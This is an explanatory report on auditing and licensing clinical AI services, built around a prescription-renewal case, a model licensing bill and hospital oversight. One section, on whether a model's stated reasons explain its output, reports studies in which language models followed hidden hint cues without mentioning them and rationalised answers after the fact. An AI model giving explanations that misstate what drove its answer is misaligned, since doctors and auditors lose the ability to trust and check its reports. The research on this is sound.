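Rare errors are much harder to compare. The careful hospital makes 50,000 renewals a year, with a serious error in 1 of every 10,000. If a tenth of its patients speak little English and the system errs twice as often for them, they would suffer about one serious error a year instead of one every two years. A single hospital would need many years of data to distinguish that difference from chance, so hospitals would have to pool their records or test the system on simulated patients.

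Outsiders often lack basic information about whom developers tested their products on. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide, cites a review of 692 AI devices authorised by the FDA. Race or ethnicity was reported for only 3.6 percent of the devices, and age was not reported for 81.6 percent.

Performance can also decay as conditions change, which engineers call drift. The Bern team watched for it with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In its common form, auditors measure a gap *x* in each period, such as the difference in accuracy between men and women. They subtract an allowance *k* for ordinary variation and add the result to a running total *S* that cannot fall below zero:

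*S*(now) = max(0, *S*(before) + *x* − *k*)

Auditors add up the amount by which the gap between groups exceeds an allowance in each period, and they investigate when the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.05, a steady gap of 0.08 adds 0.03 per period, so the total passes a threshold of 0.225 in the eighth period even though no single period looks alarming. In Bern, the gap between the sexes jumped to 0.311 in one 18-day period, and the total reached 0.231, just over the warning threshold of 0.225, before falling back. Noori and colleagues think the small number of patients in each period explains the spike, so an alarm like this should start an investigation but isn't enough to decide its outcome.

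A model's performance can change suddenly. The New York appointment model's AUROC was only 0.646 to begin with, and it fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather.

The most worrying finding from Bern was that the average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since a patient's last blood test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours. Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, and the model had apparently been trained on this pattern in a way that made a lack of tests lower the score. Researchers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it minor, but their analysis had left out the periods with missing results. The lisinopril renewal went wrong in a similar way, because the system treated an unknown potassium level as normal.

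### Who receives the findings

Audit findings are useful only to someone who can act on them. In Bern, the logs showed that 16.5 percent of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, and the unit stopped sending alerts during that hour. A hospital can make such a change without a regulator, usually through a committee set up for the purpose.

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would license AI services as providers of care and require licensed companies to report on their performance to the state every year. The state could suspend a licence if the reports showed drift. The bill says safety benchmarks "may include" accuracy by patient group, so a state could leave that measure out.

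Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, have a wider audience in mind. They are concerned with agents that make clinical decisions with little or no human oversight at the time, and propose:

1. An ethical reasoning module that reviews the agent's decisions and keeps a record of the trade-offs it considered.
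2. Explicit conditions, such as an irreversible treatment, under which a human must step in, with that person's identity on record.
3. Profiles of each patient's values and wishes, which the patient can update.
4. Tools and training that help hospital ethics committees review an agent's decisions as rigorously as a doctor's.
5. An open international collection of ethical scenarios for testing agents before and after release, with national regulators enforcing the tests.
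6. Regulatory sandboxes, meaning time-limited trials with real patients under a regulator's supervision.

The proposals would produce many more records and give several bodies a reason to read them. But Bisson and colleagues do not test any of the proposals, and their example shows how hard ethical benchmarks would be to score. A patient with advanced pancreatic cancer wants aggressive treatment despite a poor prognosis. If the agent recommends palliative care, it overrides the patient's wishes, but if it gives the treatment, the patient suffers severe side effects and dies. Doctors could reasonably defend either choice, so whoever sets the benchmark's correct answers has to decide how much a patient's wishes should count. The benchmark can measure how consistently an agent follows that decision, but not whether the decision was right.

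### Two years of snapshots

Section 6(d) of the Cicero Institute bill would require a licensed company to keep a snapshot of every version of its algorithm that it uses on patients, including the model's weights, its decision logic and the instructions its engineers wrote. The company could not alter or delete a snapshot for two years, so that state auditors could replay "the logic used in any specific patient encounter".

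To replay a particular encounter, auditors need both a snapshot of the model and the patient's data, and the clause does not mention the data. A company that kept snapshots but no inputs could show what version 4.1 does in general, but not what it did for the patient who died. MedLog stores inputs and outputs, but it only identifies the model and does not keep a copy of it.

The clause also exempts components that the company cannot access, and gives general-purpose language models from outside suppliers as an example. Many new clinical services run on such models, so their snapshots might contain only the instructions, the drug list and the rules for referring patients to a physician. Auditors can send the same inputs to the model only while the supplier still offers that version, and even then they may get a different answer.

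How much the exemption matters depends on the type of error. In the lisinopril case, the laboratory data were missing and no rule blocked a renewal without them. Auditors could find both faults without running the model. Suppose the patient had mentioned in the chat that a nurse was worried about her potassium, and the model had renewed the drug anyway. Auditors could confirm this from the chat log. But to learn whether the model regularly ignores such remarks, they would have to vary the wording and run it again, which they could not do with a retired model. The exemption also rewards companies for renting a model they cannot inspect. A legislature could reduce that advantage by requiring contracts that oblige suppliers to preserve each version.

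Two years is also short compared with the time patients have to sue. Malpractice deadlines vary by state. In Utah, a patient generally has two years from when she discovered the injury, or should have, and at most four years from the treatment. If she learns 18 months after a renewal that it damaged her kidneys, she can sue until three and a half years after the renewal. Under the bill, the company could have deleted the snapshot long before then. Courts generally expect a company to preserve evidence once it anticipates a lawsuit, but that does not help a patient whose injury the company has not heard about.

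The clause also doesn't specify when the two years begin. If they run from the day a version goes into use and the company uses that version for 20 months, it can delete the snapshot just four months after the last patient's case.

The same bill also requires companies to plan for closing down by carrying liability insurance that lasts for the state's time limit on malpractice claims plus one year. Its drafters evidently expected late claims. Keeping snapshots for the same period would close much of the gap, though in states like Utah the period would have to be based on the four-year outer limit.

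### Do a model's stated reasons explain its output?

A language model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. This is useful as an audit record only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes two studies from outside medicine that give reason to doubt that it is. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with cues that the models never mentioned in their explanations. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also rationalised their answers after the fact on ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between models.

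Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues looked for the same problem in medicine in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026). They gave 100 medical exam questions to three commercial models from 2025, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models answered 86 to 92 percent correctly. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time. Anthropic's model mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that omitted the hint could not have known what had influenced the answer. In a hospital, a mistaken note from an earlier doctor might have the same effect as the hint.

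Another of their experiments is less convincing. The models listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, and the researchers blanked out the quoted passages one at a time. Only about 10 percent of these deletions changed the answer, and Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often did not rely on the reasons they stated. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who had relied on five clues could often reach the same answer with four.

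*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 exam questions and found that correct answers often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. This might also be partly because easy questions contain more clues than a model needs.

Some evidence is more favourable to the models. Afolabi and colleagues also gave them worked examples in which the right answer was always option B. This trick had misled older models but had almost no effect on these three. So auditors need to test faithfulness separately for each model and each kind of influence, and repeat the tests as new versions appear.

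*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) compared 95 models on 87 tasks using real clinical text and found that asking for written-out reasoning consistently lowered performance. Patients also can't easily judge an answer by how it reads. In a study by Afolabi and colleagues, ten laypeople rated the three models' answers to patients' questions about equally well, while five physicians saw clear differences. The panels were small, but the result is a reason to worry about offering a bereaved family a chatbot's account of its own decision.

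An auditor can still use a stated reason as a claim to check. If the system wrote that the patient's recent blood tests were normal, the auditor could check the log to see whether it had received any test results. If it cited the patient's age, the auditor could change the age and run the case again to see whether the output changed. The reasoning traces from the ethical module that Bisson and colleagues propose would need the same checks.

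### From a finding to a responsible party

A thorough audit of the lisinopril service could establish what happened and how often to expect it, but not which party should have prevented the renewal. That depends on each party's duties under the law, contracts and professional standards.

When Decision2Care misdiagnosed a patient who had pancreatitis, the audit traced the error to an ultrasound report. If this had happened in live care, a court could still ask about the radiologist's wording, the developer's decision to give one report so much weight, the hospital's choice of confidence threshold, or the clinician's acceptance of the diagnosis. Bao and colleagues leave decisions about the system's suggestions to clinicians, and cite an American Medical Association proposal to share responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians.

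Audits affect responsibility indirectly, by changing what people know. A hospital that keeps renewing lisinopril after reading a report on missing potassium results can no longer claim that it didn't know about the problem. This gives hospitals and developers a reason to avoid commissioning audits, which strengthens the case for making them compulsory.

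## Licensing AI as a provider of care

An audit can show that a service renews lisinopril without checking potassium, but a licence would give a state the legal power to make it stop. The most detailed licensing proposal is the AI Clinical Services Act, the Cicero Institute bill that includes the two-year snapshot rule. It is a model bill, a ready-made text that state legislators can introduce as their own. It would create a new type of health care provider that delivers care through AI. Version 2.0 appeared in August 2026.

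### Which services need a licence

The bill sorts services by how much the AI does and how serious the patient's condition is. Besides advisory, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous AI, it recognises "informational" AI, which supplies facts without suggesting any action and never needs a licence. The other three fall under these rules:

| Patient's condition | Advisory AI | Supervised autonomous AI | Fully autonomous AI |
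|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No licence | Licence only if the AI orders drugs, tests or devices | Licence |
| Chronic or non-critical | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Licence if people rely on the AI in place of clinical judgement | Licence | Licence |

High blood pressure is a chronic condition, so a company whose AI authorises lisinopril renewals would need a licence whether or not a physician supervises. A chatbot that only advises the patient to keep taking lisinopril would not need one, even if no professional is involved in the conversation, because the bill counts suggestions made directly to patients as advisory. Many consumer health apps only give advice, so they would not need a licence either. This weakens one of the Cicero Institute's main arguments. In its summary of the bill, the institute says that consumer health apps now operate with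 no oversight and that licensing would bring AI "inside the regulatory tent".

Under the bill, the patient's condition is judged on the clinical information "reasonably available" at the time, and a company that reasonably relied on that information has not broken the rules if the condition later proves more serious. The bill does not specify whether "available" means what the system received or what the company could have obtained with reasonable effort. In the lisinopril case, a potassium result of 6.4 was in another clinic's records. The first meaning would give a company a legal reason not to connect those records, while the second would give it a reason to connect them.

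### From application to full licence

A company would go through these steps:

1. It applies to the state's licensing division with proof of malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000. It names an official who can receive lawsuits and, if its AI will act on patients, a physician as medical director. The division runs criminal background checks on both of them and on anyone who owns at least a tenth of the company.
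2. The division has 30 days to say what is missing from the application. If it doesn't reply, the application counts as complete.
3. The division then has 90 days to decide, or 120 if the company's data collection needs a full ethics review.
4. If the division misses that deadline, the company receives a provisional licence automatically once its official swears that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. This licence lasts 90 days or until the division decides, whichever comes first.
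5. An ordinary provisional licence lasts two years. During that time the division may limit where the company operates, how many patients it takes and which conditions it handles, and may require physicians to review a set number of decisions.
6. The company receives a full licence, valid throughout the state, if its performance matches or exceeds human benchmarks. It can apply to move up early.

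The automatic licence is the most questionable step, because an honest official can be wrong about whether a system is safe, which is why someone else should check. The perjury penalty applies only to officials who swear falsely. A service that makes 50,000 renewals a year would make about 12,000 in 90 days. Deadlines are a reasonable answer to agencies that stall, so a legislature could keep the deadline but limit the automatic licence to supervised use, with a physician approving each order until the division decides.

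The limits in step 5 are optional, and a "right to try" clause overrides some of them. Under the clause, the company may exceed any caps on location or patient numbers to treat people who consent and belong to one of several high-need groups, such as those who live in an area short of health professionals or have several chronic conditions. These groups include a large share of the patients who take long-term medicines. The clause does not affect the division's power to require physician review, which is a more important safeguard than the caps. Oddly, patients need a referral or attestation from a licensed physician to use the clause, even if they cannot get to see a doctor.

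The bill does not require separate approval for a new version of the AI. A service must stay within the specifications the company submitted, and the company reports on the service's performance once a year, so a bad update could be in use for months before the division hears about it.

### The prudent human as a benchmark

The bill requires benchmarks that match or exceed the performance of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The phrase echoes the standard of care in malpractice law, but a licensing division has to turn it into a rate, such as the number of bad renewals careful physicians would make per 10,000. In many areas of medicine, nobody has measured this rate. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked in public whether 95 percent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, or 80, or 70, and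 answered, "We don't know" (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

Even with an agreed error rate, showing that a system meets it takes many cases. If a system handles *n* cases without a serious error, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Suppose careful physicians make 2 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. Utah requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before its first phase ends. Even if none had a serious error, they could show only that the AI makes fewer than about 120 per 10,000. To get below 2 per 10,000, the system would need 15,000 renewals in a row without a serious error. A system twice as safe as the physicians would have only about a one in five chance of achieving this.

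Two years of full operation would be enough to detect the difference. At 50,000 renewals a year, the safer system would make about 10 serious errors and the physicians about 20, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. The provisional period therefore has a purpose. Capping patient numbers limits the harm a bad system can do, but it also delays the discovery that the system is bad. Having physicians review orders in the meantime eases this problem to the extent that they catch errors.

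The count also depends on someone finding the errors. The bill requires companies to report deaths, serious harm and near misses, but a company can report only what it learns about. The bill also lets the division recognise independent accreditation but doesn't require any. In Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), Azra Bihorac wants legislators to ask whether the evidence for a licence comes from an independent measurement on patients like those who will use the service, published in full. A state could meet that test if the division itself linked renewals to hospital admissions and deaths.

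### Who may set limits

The division's director alone could grant, suspend or revoke licences. A nine-member advisory board would make recommendations, which the director could ignore on most matters. But two-thirds of the board would have to approve any general rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do or makes it harder to enter the market. The director would also have to show in writing that there is substantial evidence of a risk to patients and that no milder rule would deal with it.

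The board needs a two-thirds majority, or six of its nine votes, to pass a restriction. It has four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four members with expertise in fields such as health technology, ethics, engineering or patient safety. The four experts could block any restriction by voting together, because the other members have only five votes. The governor appoints all nine and can dismiss any of them at any time without giving a reason.

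Suppose the director learns about the lisinopril death and wants a potassium test before every such renewal. The director, acting alone, could probably impose this on a company with a provisional licence as a limit on its scope, but a rule for every company in the state would need six votes. The pharmacology of lisinopril ought to count as substantial evidence, but companies could argue in court that a warning to patients would be a milder remedy. The bill also presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data, and for an uncommon harm, much of that data would come from injured patients.

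The bill forbids other licensing boards to discipline anyone, or to set rules of conduct, with the purpose or effect of restricting lawful use of a licensed AI provider. A pharmacy board probably could not tell pharmacists to refuse AI renewals of lisinopril for patients who have not had a recent blood test. A medical board could still act against a doctor for misconduct that is independent of the AI service, but it is unclear what counts as independent. If a medical director approves a protocol that ignores missing laboratory results, that might be the physician's own misconduct, or it might be participation in a licensed service, which the board could not penalise.

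One reason to put a single authority in charge is that a company answering separately to the medical, nursing and pharmacy boards might face contradictory rules. Another is that each of those boards has members whose profession competes with the AI. The bill's findings state that oversight must not protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Bihorac replies that the damages cap, the two-thirds rule and the insurance mandates plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies. Both points are fair. Requiring a simple majority vote and giving other boards a right to be consulted would address professional self-interest without giving four appointees a veto over patient safety rules.

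### A company holds the licence

The bill creates an "Autonomous AI Provider", but its definitions make the licence holder "a corporate or legal entity". Before a fully autonomous service begins, the patient must acknowledge a notice that reads "This provider is an artificial intelligence system". That is untrue under the bill's own definitions, because the provider is the company that operates the system.

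The mistake could matter if a patient dies. The family would remember that an AI treated the patient, but they would need the company's name to complain to the division or sue. The required wording includes neither the company's name nor that of the official who accepts legal papers. A better notice would state that a named company is treating the patient with AI and tell the patient where to complain.

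Licensing the company avoids several problems with making an AI system a legal person. A suspension would stop every version of the service the company runs, so the company could not carry on by replacing version 4.1 with version 4.2. Its owners could form a new company, but the background checks would identify them to the division again. Unlike the AI, the company would also have a reason to respond to sanctions.

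Under the bill, a provider–patient relationship also exists when a licensed company's AI treats a patient who reasonably relies on it, with the usual standard of care and civil liability. Doctronic tried to avoid the question of whether such a relationship exists in its terms of service. An injured patient would not need to find a human doctor who owed them a duty. The company must act solely in the patient's clinical interest and may not show advertisements during a consultation. If its AI recommends the company's own affiliates significantly more often than is normal in the region, the division may presume that the company is steering patients unlawfully, and the company must prove otherwise.

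The scheme only partly fits algorithm-centred accountability, because the state tests how the AI performs but licenses and punishes a company. It differs from institutional oversight mainly in that no licensed person makes or reviews the individual decision.

### Insurance, the damages cap and the medical director

The bill calls for malpractice cover in line with that of human specialists, such as $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. These amounts suit a doctor, whose mistakes mostly happen one at a time, but a fault in an AI system can affect every similar patient. If one fault injured ten people with claims of $1 million each, a $3 million policy would cover three of them. The bill directs the division to consider the number of patients, so the division could, and should, require far more cover.

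During the provisional period, the bill would cap damages for losses such as pain and grief, at an amount each state fills in. The cap would not limit damages for lost earnings or medical bills, and a company would lose its protection if it was grossly negligent, was reckless, committed wilful misconduct or had not substantially complied with the act. The Cicero Institute presents the cap as a way to encourage companies to enter the market. But the cap applies when the least is known about a system's safety, and it most affects people with little income to lose. If a retired patient died after a renewal, almost all the losses the family could claim for might be capped. Many states already cap such damages for human doctors, however, so an AI company there might be treated no better than a doctor.

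The medical director oversees safety protocols, the range of conditions the service handles and the rules for handing patients over to a human. Under the bill, holding this position does not count as practising medicine on individual patients and creates no "per-se professional liability" for what the AI does. It would be unfair to blame a physician for thousands of decisions they never saw. But the director controls the protocols, and a protocol that let renewals go ahead without a potassium result would be the director's own work. The words "per-se" seem to leave room for a claim over such a protocol. A legislature could remove the doubt by stating that medical directors answer for the protocols they approve.

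### Bills in the states and in Congress

Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic. The text of Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* shows how the proposal changed afterwards:

| | Iowa bill | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants licences | An 11-member board | The division's director, advised by a board of nine |
| Limits on a company's scope | During the provisional period and afterwards | During the provisional period |
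| Recommending an affiliate | The company discloses the link and shows two independent alternatives where available | The company discloses the link |
| Prompts that nudge patients to request a drug for the company's profit | Banned | No specific ban |
| Medical director | No professional liability for the AI's output | No "per-se" professional liability |
| Cap on damages for pain and grief | The state's existing malpractice limit | An amount for each state to choose |

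Most of these changes favour companies, except the wording on the medical director. The August version also requires the company to apply for its full licence and the director to find that the company has met the human benchmark. In Iowa, the board would have had to convert the licence after two years once it found that the company met the safety benchmarks. Both versions include the two-thirds rule. On Iowa's 11-member board, a restriction would have needed eight votes, so the four technology and administration experts could have blocked it there too.

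The Cicero Institute posted version 2.1 on September 25, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's account of it includes the two-year provisional licence, the 90-day deadline, the sworn statement, the human benchmark, the two-thirds vote, the bar on other boards, the damages cap and the medical director's protection. All of these are also in version 2.0, the August text, so the objections to that text still apply.

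The proposal may spread further through the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation through which state legislators share model bills. One of ALEC's legislative members submitted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act*, whose definitions, board and licence classes closely follow version 2.0. A draft becomes official ALEC policy only after a task force votes on it and ALEC's board of directors approves it, and it has no legal force until a state enacts it.

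The first state to act could influence the others. Under the Cicero bill, a company with an unrestricted licence for a similar service in another state can skip the provisional period, unless that state's rules are materially less protective, the company is in trouble there, or it wants more autonomy than it has there. Companies would therefore have a reason to start in the state with the easiest tests that still count as similar. Many states are already legislating on AI in health care. Tanner cites a Manatt Health count of more than 280 bills in the first half of 2026, 33 of which had become law in 22 states by the end of July.

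A state licence would not exempt a company from federal law. In its January memo *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), the Cicero Institute told investors and startups that they could deploy highly autonomous services "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". Like Doctronic's executives, the institute treats care by AI as the practice of medicine, which is for the states to regulate. The bill compares such services to tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. The comparison has some weight because in 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated those tests as medical devices.

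But a state legislature cannot decide what counts as a device under federal law. By its own terms, the bill authorises nothing that federal law expressly prohibits. If the FDA concluded that a prescribing system was an unapproved device, a state licence would be no defence. The agency chose not to intervene in Utah, but it could decide differently in another case.

In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act would keep the FDA involved. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced it in January 2025, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) explains that the bill would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved it. The bill is very short and changes one definition. Unlike the Cicero bill, it treats the technology itself as the practitioner.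 It contains no rules on insurance, complaints or who compensates a patient, so states would have to supply them.

### Training, privileges and a federal office

Some academics who favour licensing have looked more closely at how doctors qualify. They include Bressman, the Pennsylvania physician who wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, and Bergman and colleagues. Between them, their proposals include staged training and testing, local privileges, and a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight.

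Doctors gain independence in steps as they work under supervision. The Cicero bill includes a supervised stage only if the division requires one, and it allows for provisional licences for fully autonomous services. In a properly staged scheme, a system would have to pass each stage before reaching the next. For lisinopril, a system might first be tested on simulated patients, including many with missing blood results, then handle renewals that a physician approves, and then handle renewals that a physician checks afterwards. Because a developer can update a model overnight, a staged scheme also needs a rule on which updates send a system back for retesting.

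Local privileges come from hospital practice. A state licence allows a surgeon to practise medicine in general, but each hospital decides which operations the surgeon may perform there and can withdraw that permission. If the same approach were applied to AI, a hospital without access to outside laboratory results could refuse to let a licensed system renew lisinopril, while a hospital with those results could allow it. This suits AI well because a system's safety depends heavily on the data it receives at each site. It also gives the hospital a duty to check the system. The weakness is that services like Doctronic's reach patients at home, where no hospital oversees what the system does.

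A federal office would deal with the differences between states. The same software can run in all 50 at once, and 50 state divisions testing it separately would duplicate work and might each see too few errors to recognise a pattern. One office could pool the reports. However, it would need a new law and money from Congress, and its mistakes would affect more patients than a mistake by one state. State experiments can also start sooner. A workable arrangement would be for the federal office to test systems and for states and hospitals to decide where each one may be used.

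### Authorising a function

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, opposes medical licences for machines. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI". But on October 13, 2026, the AMA published a framework for AI agents that take over clinical functions. Its principle, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and maintained through performance. The framework uses the word "licensure", which a footnote defines as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and distinguishes from a licence to practise medicine. The AMA dealt with liability in a separate brief two weeks later.

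Bihorac sums up the disagreement by saying that the AMA would license a function while the Cicero bill would license a provider. A function might be "renewing lisinopril at the same dose for adults with a normal potassium result from the past six months". The system would then have no authority to renew the prescription of a patient with no recent result. An auditor could also spot failures more easily by comparing each order with the description.

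The two approaches are closer than they look because the Cicero licence also has limits. A company may act only within the AI's tested specifications and intended use, so one licensed to renew blood-pressure drugs could not start treating cancer. But the company writes those specifications, and the state needs a two-thirds vote to narrow them for everyone. The AMA's principle gives a system no authority until evidence supports a particular use, whereas the Cicero bill presumes that a service is authorised unless evidence shows a risk. The difference is greatest for rare harms, because there may be little evidence either way for a long time.

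Authorising functions one at a time also has drawbacks, because a general-purpose system might handle hundreds of tasks and patients often have more than one problem. Someone who asks for lisinopril may also mention dizziness, which can be a side effect of the drug or a sign of something else. A narrowly authorised system would have to pass that patient to a person, which is safe only if one is available.

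The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline doctors. In May, FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup to draft recommendations for those boards, partly in response to the growing number of state trials. The recommendations came out in December. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, reports that the Federation wants tighter oversight of AI tools that deliver medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, with standards comparable to those for doctors. The recommendations are not binding until state boards adopt them.

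Doctor-level standards seem similar to the Cicero bill's prudent-human standard, so the conflict is largely about who would apply them. In a state that passed the Cicero bill, the medical board could not impose the Federation's standards on a licensed AI company, because only the new division could regulate it. Medical boards have long experience of judging clinical conduct, mostly by investigating complaints about individual doctors. Testing software on thousands of simulated patients is different work, and many boards would have to hire people who can do it. A newly created division would have to hire experts in both clinical conduct and software testing.

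### The argument from shortage

The Cicero Institute bases its case for licensing AI on access to care. Rural hospitals are closing, specialists are scarce, and patients wait so long for care that some are harmed. On this view, a state that delays AI until all uncertainty is gone chooses to let those harms continue. It adds that telemedicine, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all won acceptance through supervised practice, and that AI can do the same. To make the services affordable, the institute's bill would bar private insurers from refusing to cover medically necessary care just because a licensed AI provided it. Payment would normally depend on patients' results or be a fixed amount per patient, which would remove the incentive to order needless tests.

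The comparison with nurse practitioners is good, but it supports a more cautious bill. Nurse practitioners complete accredited training and pass a national examination before they treat anyone independently. They gained wider authority over decades, while researchers compared their patients' results with those of doctors' patients. No state licensed them automatically when an agency missed a deadline. The history does help the Cicero Institute's case in one respect, because the AMA has fought many of those expansions and has an obvious interest in limiting competition.

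Physicians mainly object, as the Utah licensing board did, that a renewal is a clinical decision. Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI considers renewals relatively low-risk, but he told the Newsweek conference that Tanner covered that a patient's laboratory values might call for a change of dose. An AI that receives those values can check them too, and may do so more reliably than a tired doctor working through a queue. That is a good reason to make access to the values a condition of the licence, which the Cicero bill does not do.

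In July 2026, a group of organisations wrote to the Federation with two further concerns. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) argues that independent evidence of safety in renewing long-term prescriptions "remains limited", and that injured patients may struggle to find out who is responsible. It warns that some AI vendors protect themselves by contract while patients have trouble obtaining the records they need. The Cicero bill addresses responsibility fairly well, because the licensed company owes the patient a duty and must carry insurance. It addresses evidence less well, because although the provisional period would produce data, patients would be treated while the company was still collecting it. That can be acceptable when patients know about the trial and would otherwise go without care.

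Nurses object partly to what would replace them. National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, published a bill of rights on AI in 2024 that includes a right to person-to-person nursing care. The union argues that employers use AI to replace nurses and override their judgement. A supporter of licensing can reply that such a right does little for someone with no nurse or doctor within reach. But a hospital in a well-staffed city could also use a licensed AI to employ fewer people, without giving its patients any more access to care.

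The shortage argument is strongest for patients who would otherwise get no renewal at all. It gives much less support to a statewide licence, which also covers patients who can easily see a doctor. Under the Cicero bill, the division may limit a provisional licence to areas short of health professionals, but a full licence is valid statewide. A legislature that accepts the shortage argument could keep the geographic limit until data show that the AI does at least as well as the doctors it would replace.

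## The hospital as the accountable body

Whatever a state decides about licensing, each hospital still chooses which AI systems to install, if any, and sets the workflow around them. It can also compare results across thousands of patients and switch a system off. Supporters of institutional oversight argue that the hospital should answer for the results because it has this control.

No clinician has all of these powers. A physician who approved the lisinopril renewal would have seen one patient without a potassium result, whereas the hospital could have noticed that hundreds of renewals were going out without one. The developer can also compare results and change the model, but it does not control the clinic's laboratory connections or decide who takes over when the system stops.

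These powers are less complete than they appear in the argument. Hospitals often receive AI as part of a larger product. In 2024, 80 percent of hospitals that used predictive AI (models that estimate how likely an outcome is) got at least some of it from their electronic records supplier, according to ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health information technology. In March 2026 Epic, the largest of these suppliers, announced a product that lets any member of a hospital's staff set up AI agents, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*. A hospital that reviews only what it buys would miss those agents. Hospitals also can't easily switch off a renewal service if they have dismissed the people who used to do the work.

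### A hospital's own duty of care

The argument rests legally on a hospital's direct duty to its patients, which the Supreme Court of Illinois helped to establish in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). Dorrence Darling broke his leg playing college football, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a plaster cast. His toes became swollen, dark and cold. After two weeks he moved to another hospital, where surgeons eventually amputated the leg below the knee. The doctor settled for $40,000 before the trial, and the jury awarded $150,000 against the hospital, less the settlement.

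The court rejected the hospital's argument that, because only a licensed individual can practise medicine, a corporation does its duty by choosing its doctors with care. It held that the jury could reasonably find negligence in the nurses' failure to check the circulation often enough and to alert the hospital's administration when the doctor did not act. The jury could also blame the hospital for never reviewing the doctor's work or requiring a second opinion. Wiet, a former general counsel of a Chicago hospital, later counted more than 340 cases that cited the decision.

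A hospital that ignores warnings about an AI system is in a similar position to the hospital in *Darling*. If pharmacists keep noticing prescriptions renewed without blood results and have nobody to tell, the fault lies in how the hospital organises its work. But that case concerned the supervision of a doctor, and courts have decided few cases about clinical AI.

Under the decision, accreditation standards and a hospital's own bylaws can also serve as evidence of what the hospital should have done, as PastPaperHero's *Darling v. Charleston Cmty. Mem'l Hosp*, a brief for law students, explains. Guidance on AI could be used in the same way. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, expect voluntary guidelines from reputable bodies to influence what courts regard as reasonable care. They add that a doctor who is sued could cite such guidelines to argue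 that the hospital is responsible.

### From credentialing doctors to approving software

For doctors, hospitals carry out this duty through credentialing, through which they grant and withdraw local privileges. The hospital checks a surgeon's licence, training and history of malpractice claims. A committee of doctors then recommends which procedures to allow, and the hospital's board decides. Colleagues usually observe the surgeon's first few cases, and the hospital reviews the results from then on.

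A white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, recommends that hospitals look to specialty societies for guidance on training and credentialing clinicians to use particular AI tools. This would test the clinician, but credentialing the tool itself would be harder. A hospital assessing a doctor can rely on a state agency having already checked the doctor's basic competence, and Palmieri and colleagues point out that no such agency exists for AI.

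A hospital can stop using an AI tool immediately, while a doctor who is about to lose privileges can usually demand a hearing. But other hospitals are less likely to hear about the withdrawal. American hospitals must report lasting restrictions on a doctor's privileges to a national data bank, which other hospitals check before they appoint that doctor. They have no equivalent duty when they withdraw an AI tool, so another hospital could buy it without learning of the problem.

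### One tool from request to withdrawal

The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals, works with more than 22,000 healthcare organisations. In September 2025 it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which CHAI (2025) announced as the first of several steps. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, safety reports, bias and training. The month before, the AMA had published an eight-step toolkit that begins by making named executives accountable. The toolkit also sets out the minimum contents of a hospital's AI policy, including permitted and prohibited uses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*.

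If the hospital in the lisinopril case had followed such a process, the head of the outpatient clinic would first have submitted a request explaining what the renewal service does, which patients it would handle and what data it would receive. Cheney (2025) reports in *New AMA Guidance on AI Adoption and Governance Is Essential for CMOs* that the AI committee at UMass Memorial Health, a real hospital system in Massachusetts, includes clinicians, IT staff, lawyers, risk managers, ethicists and health equity staff. For a prescribing tool, one of the clinicians should be a pharmacist, who would probably ask about potassium.

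The committee would then rate the tool's risk. Joint Commission and CHAI suggest considering how close the tool is to patient care decisions and what could go wrong if it performs badly. A scheduling tool might need only an occasional check. The renewal service authorises drugs, so it belongs in the highest category.

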